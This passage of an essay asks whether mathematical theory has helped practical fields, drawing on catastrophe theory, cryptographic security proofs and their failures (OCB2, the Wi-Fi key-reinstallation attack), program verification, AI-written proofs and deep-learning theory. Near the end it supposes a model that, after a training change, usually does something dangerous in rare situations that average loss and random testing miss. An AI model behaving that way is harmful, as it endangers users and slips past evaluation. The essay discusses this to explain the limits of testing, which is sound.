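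The most popular form was the cusp, which has two controlling conditions, a and b. The system's state x satisfies

x³ − ax − b = 0

If a is negative, x changes smoothly with b. If a is 3, there are two stable states whenever b lies between −2 and 2. If the system starts in the lower state and b slowly increases, x rises gradually until b reaches 2, where the lower state disappears at x = −1 and the system jumps to x = 2. If b then decreases, the system stays in the upper state until b falls to −2.

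Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician at the University of Warwick, used the cusp to describe a dog that is both angry and afraid. As its anger grows, the dog keeps cowering, then suddenly attacks, and it goes on attacking after its anger has dropped below the level that triggered the attack. Zeeman and his colleagues also applied catastrophe theory to heartbeats, nerve impulses, anorexia, stock market crashes and prison riots. *Newsweek* reported that the theory had been compared to the invention of calculus.

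In *Nature* in 1977, Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann argued that these applications relied on vague qualitative reasoning, false precision and unjustified mathematical assumptions. The riot model, for example, measured prisoners' "tension" partly by counting reports of sickness and welfare visits. Thom's theorem describes the shape of a jump only near one point, and only after the axes are stretched by an unknown amount, so it cannot be used to predict how angry a dog must be before it bites. The theorem also assumes that the system minimises some quantity, and nobody knows what that quantity is for a dog.

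Supporters replied that the critics had picked the weakest examples. The physicist Michael Berry defended the theory's uses in physics, and Zeeman regarded his models as hypotheses for experimenters to test. Thom had never expected much numerical prediction from the theory and valued it more as a language for describing forms. These replies are a fair defense of the mathematics, but they don't justify the riot model, and the social applications had attracted much of the publicity. Most researchers lost interest within a few years. The economist Barkley Rosser later argued that his profession had overreacted and abandoned useful models along with the bad ones.

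Catastrophe theory lasted best where people knew what the system minimised or could write down its equations. Berry and others used it to explain the bright lines that sunlight makes on the bottom of a swimming pool, and engineers used it to study buckling. In 1978, Donald Ludwig, Dixon Jones and C. S. Holling published a model of the spruce budworm, whose caterpillars strip the forests of eastern Canada. They wrote equations for how fast the budworms multiply and how fast birds eat them, estimated the rates from field data, and derived a cusp from them instead of assuming one. As a forest matures, the budworms eventually multiply faster than the birds can eat them, and the resulting outbreak does not end when the foliage thins a little.

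## Do proofs of security and correctness make software safe?

The budworm model needed rates estimated from field data. Software seems to need less measurement, because a program is a set of exact instructions, and people can in principle work out what it will do by reading it. Cryptographers try to prove that a design keeps attackers out, and other computer scientists try to prove that a program does what it should. Both kinds of proof have prevented real faults. When proved systems failed anyway, the cause was usually something the proof left out, and occasionally a mistake in the proof.

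### From a broken code to a factored number

A security reduction is a proof that anyone who could break a design could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption method has one of the simplest. The receiver picks two large secret primes and publishes their product, N. To send a number x, the sender squares it, divides by N and transmits the remainder. The receiver can use the primes to recover x.

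The first step is to define the attacker, who here sees N and the transmitted remainders and has limited computing time. The second is to define a break, here finding a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by N. The last is to show that a break would reveal the factors of N, which nobody knows how to find quickly on an ordinary computer when N is large.

Suppose N is 77. Someone who wants its factors picks 10, squares it to get 100, divides by 77, and gives the attacker the remainder, 23. The only numbers below 77 whose squares leave that remainder are 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the attacker can't tell which one the person picked. If the attacker answers 45, the difference from 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. If the answer is 32, the difference is 22, which shares the factor 11. The other two answers don't help, so it takes two attempts on average. Finding a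 shared factor is quick even for enormous numbers, so a fast way to break the code would also be a fast way to factor N.

The result depends heavily on what cryptographers assume an attacker can do. Suppose attackers can borrow the receiver's decoding device for an hour and feed it remainders of their choice. They can then use the device's answers in the procedure above to factor N and read every message from then on. The theorem is still true, but attackers can now use it to break the system. Cryptographers now usually assume that attackers can have any message decrypted except the one they want to read.

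### A standard that waited for its proofs

TLS is the protocol that protects most web traffic. Engineers released its earlier versions, then patched them after researchers broke them. But for version 1.3, which it began preparing in 2014, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the standard, published more than two dozen drafts. Cryptographers analysed these before anyone had to rely on the result.

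The designers of TLS 1.3 changed parts of the protocol to suit the security proofs. In TLS 1.2, the last messages of the opening handshake already used the key that would protect the data, so an attacker could test a candidate key on those messages. This violated the usual definition of a secure key exchange, which requires that an attacker be unable to tell the real key from a random string. TLS 1.3 uses separate keys for the handshake and the data. The designers also removed old options that had led to attacks.

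In 2016 Cas Cremers and three colleagues used a program called Tamarin to look for attacks on the tenth draft of TLS 1.3 and on a proposed option that let users prove their identity late in a connection. They found that a malicious server could pose as one of its visitors to another server. The designers then changed what the visitor signs, two years before the final standard appeared in August 2018.

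Earlier proofs had not covered devices that share a secret key in advance and can both start and accept connections. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack on such devices, called Selfie. An attacker sends a device's own messages back to it, and the device connects to itself but treats the connection as one to its partner. But this way of using TLS is uncommon, and the main handshake has held up much better than its predecessors did. The designers of TLS had time to wait for the theorists and were free to change the protocol, whereas bridge designers could not change the wind.

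### Fourteen years with a wrong proof

OCB2, which Phillip Rogaway published in 2004, hides a message and attaches a tag so that the receiver can detect tampering. It uses a block cipher, E, which scrambles 128 bits at a time with a secret key. OCB2 encrypts each block M except the last as

C = D ⊕ E(D ⊕ M)

where D is a secret mask that depends on the block's position. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, so applying the same string twice cancels it. For a full last block the formula is

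C = M ⊕ E(D ⊕ 128)

where 128 is the length of the block.

An attacker can exploit the similarity between the formulas. Suppose someone encrypts a two-block message whose first block is the number 128. The first encrypted block is then D ⊕ E(D ⊕ 128), which contains the string that OCB2 would use to encrypt a one-block message. The attacker combines this encrypted block with 128 and sends the result as a complete one-block message. The masks cancel, and the correct tag is the second original block combined with its encrypted version. An attacker who knows the original message can compute this tag without the key, so the receiver accepts the forgery.

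Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, published an attack on OCB2 and checked it on reference code. Other researchers extended it within weeks. The combined paper, *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019), describes how to forge any message and recover complete texts. OCB2 had been an international standard since 2009, and the attacks led to its removal. Rogaway had relied on a correct theorem about OCB2's method of adding masks, but the theorem holds only if the scheme using it follows certain technical restrictions, and OCB2 did not always follow them.

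OCB3, a later version, is immune to these attacks. But *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* reports a small flaw in OCB3's proof, again because of an unstated condition. A nonce is a number that the sender uses only once with a given key. If the nonces are short, an attacker may be able to destroy both secrecy and protection against forgery until the users change the key.

### The same Wi-Fi key, installed twice

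WPA2 protects Wi-Fi networks. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that its handshake between a device and an access point keeps their key secret and confirms who is taking part. The proof was sound, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens attacked the handshake without contradicting either result.

The handshake has four messages. After the third, the device installs the key and starts numbering the packets it sends. If the attacker blocks the fourth message, the access point assumes that the third was lost and sends it again. The device then installs the same key a second time and starts the numbering again from the beginning. Wi-Fi encryption combines each packet with a string computed from the key and the packet's number, so two packets now share a string. Combining the encrypted packets cancels it:

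(M₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ S) = M₁ ⊕ M₂

An attacker who can guess one packet can therefore read the other. The key remains secret, as He and colleagues had proved, but they had not modelled when a device installs it. The result was worse on some Android and Linux devices, because the software erased the key after first installing it and installed a string of zeros the second time. Manufacturers could fix the problem with a software update.

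### Are security proofs worth having?

In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), Koblitz and Menezes told a general mathematical audience that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often leads to misleading papers. Koblitz was an insider who had co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, which is widely used. The later overview *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* covers fifteen years of their criticisms, including fallacious proofs and definitions that omit ways of attacking real devices.

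One of their examples resembles the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, where designers relied on a theory to leave out a protection. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published a new version of a key agreement method that Menezes had helped design. Krawczyk dropped a check on incoming keys because his security proof seemed to make it unnecessary. Menezes showed that without the check an attacker could recover a victim's private key, and identified the errors in the proof.

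They also complain about reductions that lose too much security. If solving the hard problem takes H steps and the reduction has to run the attacker r times, the theorem guarantees only that an attack takes at least about H/r steps. In Rabin's method r is about 2, so the loss is small. But if H is 2¹²⁸ and r is 2⁶⁰, the guarantee is only 2⁶⁸ steps, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker. Users could choose longer keys to compensate, but these are slower, and designers often ignore the loss.

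In 2006 the theorist Oded Goldreich accused the pair of misunderstanding theoretical research in cryptography, and wrote that it felt ridiculous to have to reply. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory in 2007, suggesting that theorists and practitioners both overlook what a result means for real systems. Defenders can also point out that a design may be secure even if its proof is flawed. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the 1994 proof for OAEP, a way of preparing messages for encryption, but other cryptographers soon proved that OAEP was secure in its most common use.

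OCB2 gives both sides some support. Inoue and Minematsu write that people widely believed it was secure because of the proofs, so the proofs may have discouraged attempts to break it. But years of extensive study by traditional methods had also missed the flaw. The researchers traced it to a condition in a theorem and proposed repairs that come with proofs. Koblitz and Menezes seem right that the word "provable" is too strong, but without exact definitions, cryptographers would have found it harder to see what had gone wrong.

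### What does it mean to prove a program correct?

Rabin's theorem is about a method, and a programmer can still make mistakes when writing that method as code. To rule those out, someone must write a specification and prove that the program meets it. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare published rules for such proofs.

Binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list, is a standard example. The program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. The specification requires it to return the target's position or report that it is missing. The proof shows that if the target is in the list, it always lies between the positions "low" and "high". This is true at the start, and each step keeps it true. The range also shrinks with each step, so the program must finish.

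Jon Bentley published a proof like this in the 1980s. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, a Google engineer, reported that the version in the Java programming language had contained a bug for about nine years. The code found the middle by adding low to high and halving the sum. Java's ordinary integers stop at 2,147,483,647, and larger sums wrap round to negative numbers. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.4 billion, the sum comes out as −1,694,967,296. Bentley's proof had the same problem because it assumed that computers can add integers of any size.

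A complete specification is harder to write than it looks. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the program return a list in order, then a program that always returns an empty list can be proved correct, even though it is useless.

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs would never give people much reason to trust programs. Mathematicians trust a theorem because others have read the proof, discussed it and used the result. They thought nobody would do this for a proof about a program, because such proofs are long and dull. They also expected the specifications of real systems to be nearly as complicated as the systems themselves, and programmers change real systems all the time.

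Machine checking answers part of this objection. In a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly called Coq) or Lean, people write the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Nobody has to read the proof, but people still have to judge whether the specification describes what they want.

Hoare himself came to think that he and others had overestimated the need for proof. In a 1996 paper he asked how software had become so reliable without it, and credited careful reviews, targeted tests, the steady removal of bugs from products already in use, and deliberate over-engineering. He thought theory had helped indirectly, by giving programmers clearer concepts. Boilers became safer in much the same way. But these methods can leave a program that fails on one input in a billion, which an ordinary user will seldom enter but an attacker will look for.

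### What testers found in proved software

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah reported a large test of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs. They ran each one through several compilers, and if the translated programs gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

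One of these was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that translation preserves a program's meaning. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs at eight times the length of the compiler. The testers found that an early version produced wrong code, but they traced the fault to a part that the proof did not cover. Another fault arose because CompCert's description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. They found no bugs in the proved middle part of CompCert, although they had found bugs in that part of all the other compilers. By early 2011 they had tested the latest version for about six years of processor time without making it produce wrong code.

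Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked at three verified distributed systems in 2017. Programs of this kind keep data consistent across several computers, even when some of them crash. The researchers found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the unproved code that connects the system to the network and operating system
- 3 in the specifications
- 2 in the verification tools, one of which could approve a program after the prover had crashed

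The researchers spent months looking for bugs in the proved protocols and found none. Both studies suggest that a proof works well for the parts of the software it covers, and that testers should concentrate on where that coverage ends.

### From twenty person-years to a few weeks

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software projects. The best-known exception is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs may do. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof for its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines.

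AI systems have very quickly reduced the work that proofs require. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that proofs suit these systems because a checker rejects any nonsense a model writes, and the model tries again. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, give a rare direct comparison. Three people had worked for five months to verify a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal relies on. An AI system produced a new proof in 11.4 hours for $466.99, using the main specifications and a set of trusted facts that people had already supplied.

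Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced a bigger project with the company Theorem in October. The project started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to open-source libraries and watches for crashes. Such tests can't cover every input. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs of just 16 bytes, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

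Anthropic's model Claude turned these tests into theorems and proved them for 239 test programs from 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each theorem establishes that the compiled program will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes. The program won't crash, fail one of its own checks or misuse memory, which attackers often exploit to take control. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof, all checked by Rocq, and hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

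The theorems hold for single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux in place of the real system. They cover only the parts of a library that a test program uses. Claude patched some libraries before the proofs, so those proofs apply to the patched versions. Anthropic also published specifications for programs that it could not verify, and the totals of 239 and 123 exclude these.

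Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on other processors (x86 or ARM) and with a different version of the standard C library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first proof for a complete program on x86. The proof assumes one specific processor model, and the program may still crash while starting up.

The theorems are also weaker than the one for seL4, which establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires. A library that always gives the wrong answer can still exit normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs of this sort, which rarely cause a failure that automatic tools would notice. They break a program's implicit rules, which someone has to write down to rule the bugs out.

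### Who checks the specification?

AI systems can write specifications too, but not yet reliably. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a case in which researchers asked a model to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model wrote a version in which x had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, the proof checker Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5 per cent meant what they should.

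Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary. But the examples support their claim, and the problem would be worse for proposals to prove AI systems safe, where people don't agree even on an informal specification.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, connected a security proof for Signal's protocol to the machine code that carries it out. Vanhoef and Piessens had attacked WPA2 in the gap between proof and code. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. In November 2026 Google DeepMind had human experts review every specification, according to the announcement quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. A reader of Schneier's blog asked who was going to read six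 million lines, an objection De Millo and his colleagues might have made. A proof checker makes that reading unnecessary, but people still have to get the 26,000 trusted lines right, which is a lot to check.

The researchers found no new flaws in Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that they tested their specifications by putting two old bugs back into the code and proving that each violated a security theorem. A specification that was too weak would have let the bugs through. The proofs cover a small program for conversations between two people and assume that the underlying ciphers are secure. They don't cover key generation and, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, they also leave out group chats, the phone apps and side channels, such as the time a calculation takes. Someone who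 takes control of a user's phone can still read the messages on it.

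## What has theory predicted about neural networks?

Proofs about software start from code that somebody wrote for a purpose, but a neural network's behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers learned during training.

Training repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error. Take a network with a single parameter, w, that multiplies its input by w. The input is 2 and the right answer is 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error, which serves as the loss, is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so raising w slightly will lower the loss. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times a learning rate from w. At a learning rate of 0.05, w rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to about 6. At 0.3, w overshoots to 5.8 and the loss rises to about 31. Real training updates all the parameters at once, many thousands of times, usually with a small batch of examples at each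 step.

A network generalises if it does well on examples it was not trained on. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Engineers train a network on 50,000 of them and measure its test error on the other 10,000. Theorists wanted to predict how far apart the training error and the test error could be.

### A guarantee of at most 1,900 per cent

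Suppose someone picks one classifier before seeing any data and tries it on n random examples. The chance that its measured error is too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). If training instead chooses among M classifiers, the chance that any of them looks that much too good is at most M times as large. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the largest gap to expect between training and test error:

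ε = √((ln M + ln 20) / 2n)

With 1,000 classifiers and 50,000 photographs, the gap is at most 1 percentage point. But a small image network may have 1,649,402 parameters. If the computer uses 32 bits for each, M is 2 to the power of 52.8 million, and the bound on the gap rises to 1,913 percentage points. Error rates can't exceed 100 per cent, so this bound doesn't limit the gap at all. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points would take about 1.8 billion photographs.

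A more refined version replaces ln M with the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way. A straight line can separate three points on a page in every way, but not four. This version still doesn't give a useful guarantee, because a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of parameters. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) explains that such bounds therefore need at least as many examples as parameters to be informative.

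Engineers could do without the guarantee because they could measure the error on 10,000 test photographs. These were not used in training, so M is 1, and the same formula gives a true error at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. This holds only if future photographs come from the same source as the test photographs.

### Learning labels that mean nothing

The bound might merely have been loose, because training may reach only a small, simple subset of the possible networks, and a better calculation would count only those. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this by giving every training image a random label, so that there was no relationship between images and labels to learn. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. These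 are the results without the usual techniques for keeping a network simple.

| Images and labels | Right on training images | Right on test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks memorised the random labels, taking only a little longer than they took to learn the true ones. They could also memorise labels for images of pure noise. So the networks that training can reach are not a simple subset. Any bound that covers all of them must also cover the one that memorised random labels, which has a gap of 90 points between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Refining such bounds therefore could not have explained the good results on true labels. The simplifying techniques didn't explain them either, since adding them raised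 test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from about 86 to 89 per cent.

Textbooks had warned that a model with no training error would typically predict badly. The theorem did not imply this. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that it gives a condition for having a guarantee, and that a network can do well without one. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues enlarged several kinds of model step by step. The test error fell, rose as the models became just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then fell again as they grew further.

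Later researchers did find bounds that work. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that nobody ever needed to rethink generalisation, because a decades-old kind of bound already covers these cases. It depends on the particular network that training finds, and on how small a file can hold it:

ε = √((K ln 2 + 2 ln K + ln 20) / 2n)

Here K is the size of the file in bits, using a code chosen before training. The small image network takes up 6.6 megabytes, but if it can be compressed to 500 bytes, the gap is at most 17 points. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels can't be compressed that far, because the labels alone contain about 166,000 bits. For that size the formula gives a limit of 107 points, which correctly rules nothing out, since the gap can never exceed 100. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this type to guarantee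 an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

For language models, the guarantees are much weaker. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of the small version of GPT-2 at 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) warns that many such bounds apply only to a compressed version of the network, which may behave differently from the one people use.

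Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that appeal to the simplicity of a single network, because how short a description is depends on the language used. One popular measure of simplicity, the overall size of the weights, had already failed to track error in one test. When Zhang and colleagues processed images of handwritten digits before fitting a simple model to them, the error halved although the measure rose from 220 to 390. Wilson's bound partly answers Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection, since it holds for any code chosen beforehand. But someone has to train and compress a network before applying the bound, and the bound doesn't explain why training on real photographs finds networks that compress so well. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to compress better.

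### Forecasting the loss of a larger model

Before spending millions on a language model, engineers want to know how good it will be. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical p of about 14 per cent.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose first author was Jared Kaplan, the physicist Open Philanthropy had consulted in 2016, showed that this loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. Later researchers added a constant to make the curve fit better, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains:

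L = L∞ + A/C^α

C is the amount of computation in training, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computation was used, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find L∞, A and α by fitting the curve to results from small models.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated the effects of model size and data:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a bigger model and more data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.99. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens needs only slightly more computation, and its predicted loss is 1.94. Hoffmann's group trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. The following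 year OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also said that some of GPT-4's abilities had been hard to predict.

These forecasts are impressive, but they come from measurement. Nobody derived the exponents from assumptions about networks or text, and the measured values are not very secure. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024, they got 0.37 for the second exponent instead of 0.28. A fitted curve also doesn't show where it will stop holding.

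*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes a popular theory of why the curve has this shape, which is that the power law comes from power laws in the data. In one version, from Eric Michaud and colleagues in 2023, predicting text takes many separate skills, and the k-th most common is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A model with room for N skills learns the N most common. The loss from the rest is then proportional to 1/N^a, which is a scaling law. Predicting the exponent this way would require counting how often each skill is needed, and nobody knows how to do that for real text. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), no theory can reliably predict the exponents in realistic cases.

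### Tuning a large network on a small one

A scaling law assumes that engineers train each model well, which depends on settings such as the learning rate. They can try hundreds of settings on a small model but not on one that costs millions to train, and the best settings usually change with model size. In one ordinary network, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the number of units in each layer (the width) grew from 256 to 8,192.

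Each unit in a neural network adds up signals from n others. At the start of training the weights are random, so the signals partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. Engineers therefore scale the starting weights by 1/√n. But training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the resulting changes in the signals don't cancel, and their sum grows as n. In a network 16 times as wide, a single step can change the output 16 times as much. Lowering the learning rate for every layer doesn't fix this, because the layers without the problem would then hardly learn.

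Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, gives each layer its own correction for width. In a simple network with three layers of weights, the first layer's learning rate is proportional to the width, the middle layer's stays the same, and the last layer's is inversely proportional to the width. The last layer also starts with smaller weights. With these corrections, a training step changes each layer's signals by about the same amount at any width. As the width increases, the network's training approaches a limit, and so do the best settings. The same settings should therefore suit any two networks wide enough to be near that limit.

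In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tried this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They shrank its width from 4,096 to 256, leaving about 40 million parameters, and searched for good settings on the small model. Then they copied those settings unchanged to the large one. The search used 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. In the first test in the table, the model has to give the last word of a passage, and in the second, a sensible continuation of a text. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

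| Test | 6.7 billion, tuned by μP | 6.7 billion, original settings | 13 billion, original settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word, no examples given | 73.5 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| Last word, several examples given | 74.7 | 79.1 | 81.3 |
| Continuation, no examples given | 72.0 | 67.4 | 70.9 |

Overall the model did about as well as the one twice its size, though the second row is an exception. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of μP, because the model tuned by μP used more precise arithmetic, without which training kept breaking down, and a re-run of the original settings used a different attention mechanism by mistake. A smaller experiment on translation is more convincing. Settings from a model a quarter as wide made training break down with ordinary scaling, but with μP they gave a median score of 35.33, compared with 35.00 for tuning the full model directly with the same amount of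 computation.

μP is a theory in the full sense, because theorists derived the corrections from an idealisation, the infinitely wide network, and then tested them. Engineers can also change a network to fit the theory. But the theory has limits. It doesn't cover settings that control overfitting, and the best spread of starting weights did not carry over well to deeper networks. Nor is it clear why μP is so useful. The small model has to be wide enough for its best settings to match the large model's, yet its loss is still far worse, or nobody would bother to train the large one. Yang and colleagues called this a puzzle. Four years later, Simon and colleagues report evidence that a few properties of the network settle quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings, but they say the theory still does not fully account for the method's success.

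### A mechanics of learning?

Simon and colleagues think results like these are the beginnings of a science, which they call learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks without any nonlinear steps, for example, learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and ordinary networks often do something similar.
- Very large networks become simpler to describe as their width or depth approaches infinity.
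- Some overall measurements, such as the loss, follow simple laws.
- Theorists can separate the effects of different settings, as they did with μP.
- Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

One of the laws can be checked on the single-parameter network, whose loss has a curvature of 8. Each step multiplies w's distance from its best value by 1 minus the learning rate times the curvature. At a learning rate of 0.3, this factor is −1.4, so w overshoots further each time. Training is stable only if the curvature is below 2 divided by the learning rate. In real networks, the greatest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about this limit, then stay there. Theorists can now explain why it stays there and predict the path of training closely. Their best results are for training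 that uses all the examples at every step, which is not how large models are trained.

Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions about typical networks to rigorous bounds on the worst case. This is a sensible choice after the random-label experiment. A bound that must hold for every possible set of labels gives little information about how a network will perform on photographs of cats, just as a physicist could not derive the gas laws if they had to hold for every possible arrangement of molecules.

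Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. They respond to the complaint that decades of theory have produced little by saying that researchers have only recently had such successful networks to measure. They defend solvable models against the charge of being far too primitive by arguing that partial theories such as μP already help with large models. Some critics say the field needs a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues think it needs both. Others expect AI to work out the theory first. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that people will make the breakthroughs with AI's help, and add that people overseeing AI will need a theory they can read. Their point about oversight seems stronger than their prediction about who will make the breakthroughs, given how many theorems AI systems now prove.

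Their claims about safety are mostly hopes. They argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory could identify the quantities that matter. They also want to give mechanistic interpretability, the study of the parts inside trained networks, firmer foundations, for instance by working out when a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's activity. They see singular learning theory, which studies training through the geometry of the loss, as having the same goal but different tools. But they concede that the study of a model's goals and personality is the level furthest from their own. They compare their project to thermodynamics, which grew out of the steam engine, though Carnot's theory did not prevent boiler explosions.

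### Average loss and rare behaviour

A forecast of average loss can be almost perfect and still miss the behaviour that matters most. Suppose a model gives a harmless response a probability of 0.5 in a situation that comes up once in a million tokens. After a change in training, that probability falls to 0.001, and the model usually does something dangerous instead. Its average loss rises by only about 0.000006. The average losses of the two versions of the 6.7-billion-parameter model, with new and original settings, differed by 0.05, about 8,000 times as much.

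Testing on random cases has a similar weakness. If a model passes 10,000 of them without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. Over a billion uses, that could still mean up to 300,000 failures.

Failures can also lie outside the data. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a classifier can be right on every example its data source could produce and still go wrong after a tiny change to the input. In a simple example, points on a page are positive if they lie right of centre and negative if they lie left, and all the data fall on a horizontal line through the centre. A classifier that adds a tenth of a point's horizontal position to its vertical position, and goes by the sign of the sum, is right about all the data. But if a point 1 unit right of centre moves down 0.2 units, the sum becomes 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and the classifier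 wrongly calls it negative. An attacker would look for such points, and they may also turn up by accident when a model is used in a new situation.

The classical bounds would not help here even if they were tight. They are worst-case results because they hold for any source of data, but they limit only the average error over examples from that source.

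## How much can a handful of historical cases prove?

Nobody chose the historical cases at random from all the times theorists entered a practical field, so they are a weaker guide to the future than a random sample would be. But there are several general explanations of when mathematics helps, and the cases can at least show where each one fails.

### Wigner's predictable machines

Wigner (1960) argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* that nobody can explain why mathematics works so well in physics. Newton could check his law of gravity only to about 4 per cent, yet it turned out to be accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent.

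But Wigner, a physicist, also thought that such laws had a "strictly limited scope". Astronomers can use the law of gravity to calculate where a planet will go once they know its position and speed, but not to explain why it is there. So physicists can predict events only in exceptional circumstances, when they know everything about the present that matters. Engineers can create such circumstances by building machines such as radars and nuclear reactors, which were Wigner's examples.

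This explains quite well why Richardson's weather forecast failed although his method was basically sound. It also explains why theory did well with TLS 1.3 and the doctors' clearinghouse, where people wrote the rules themselves. It fits the first large reactor at Hanford less well. Wigner led the physicists who designed the reactor, which lost power within hours because they had left xenon out of their calculations. People can build a machine whose behavior is simple enough to calculate and still not know whether they have included everything that matters.

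Wigner also worried about false theories that predict well. Physicists regard the free-electron theory of metals as a crude approximation, but it explained better than the fuller theory why an insulator can resist current 10²⁶ times as strongly as a metal. The single-layer weather model of 1950 was a similar case. A false theory can be good enough for safety if people use it only under conditions where it has been tested.

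### Warnings from two mathematicians

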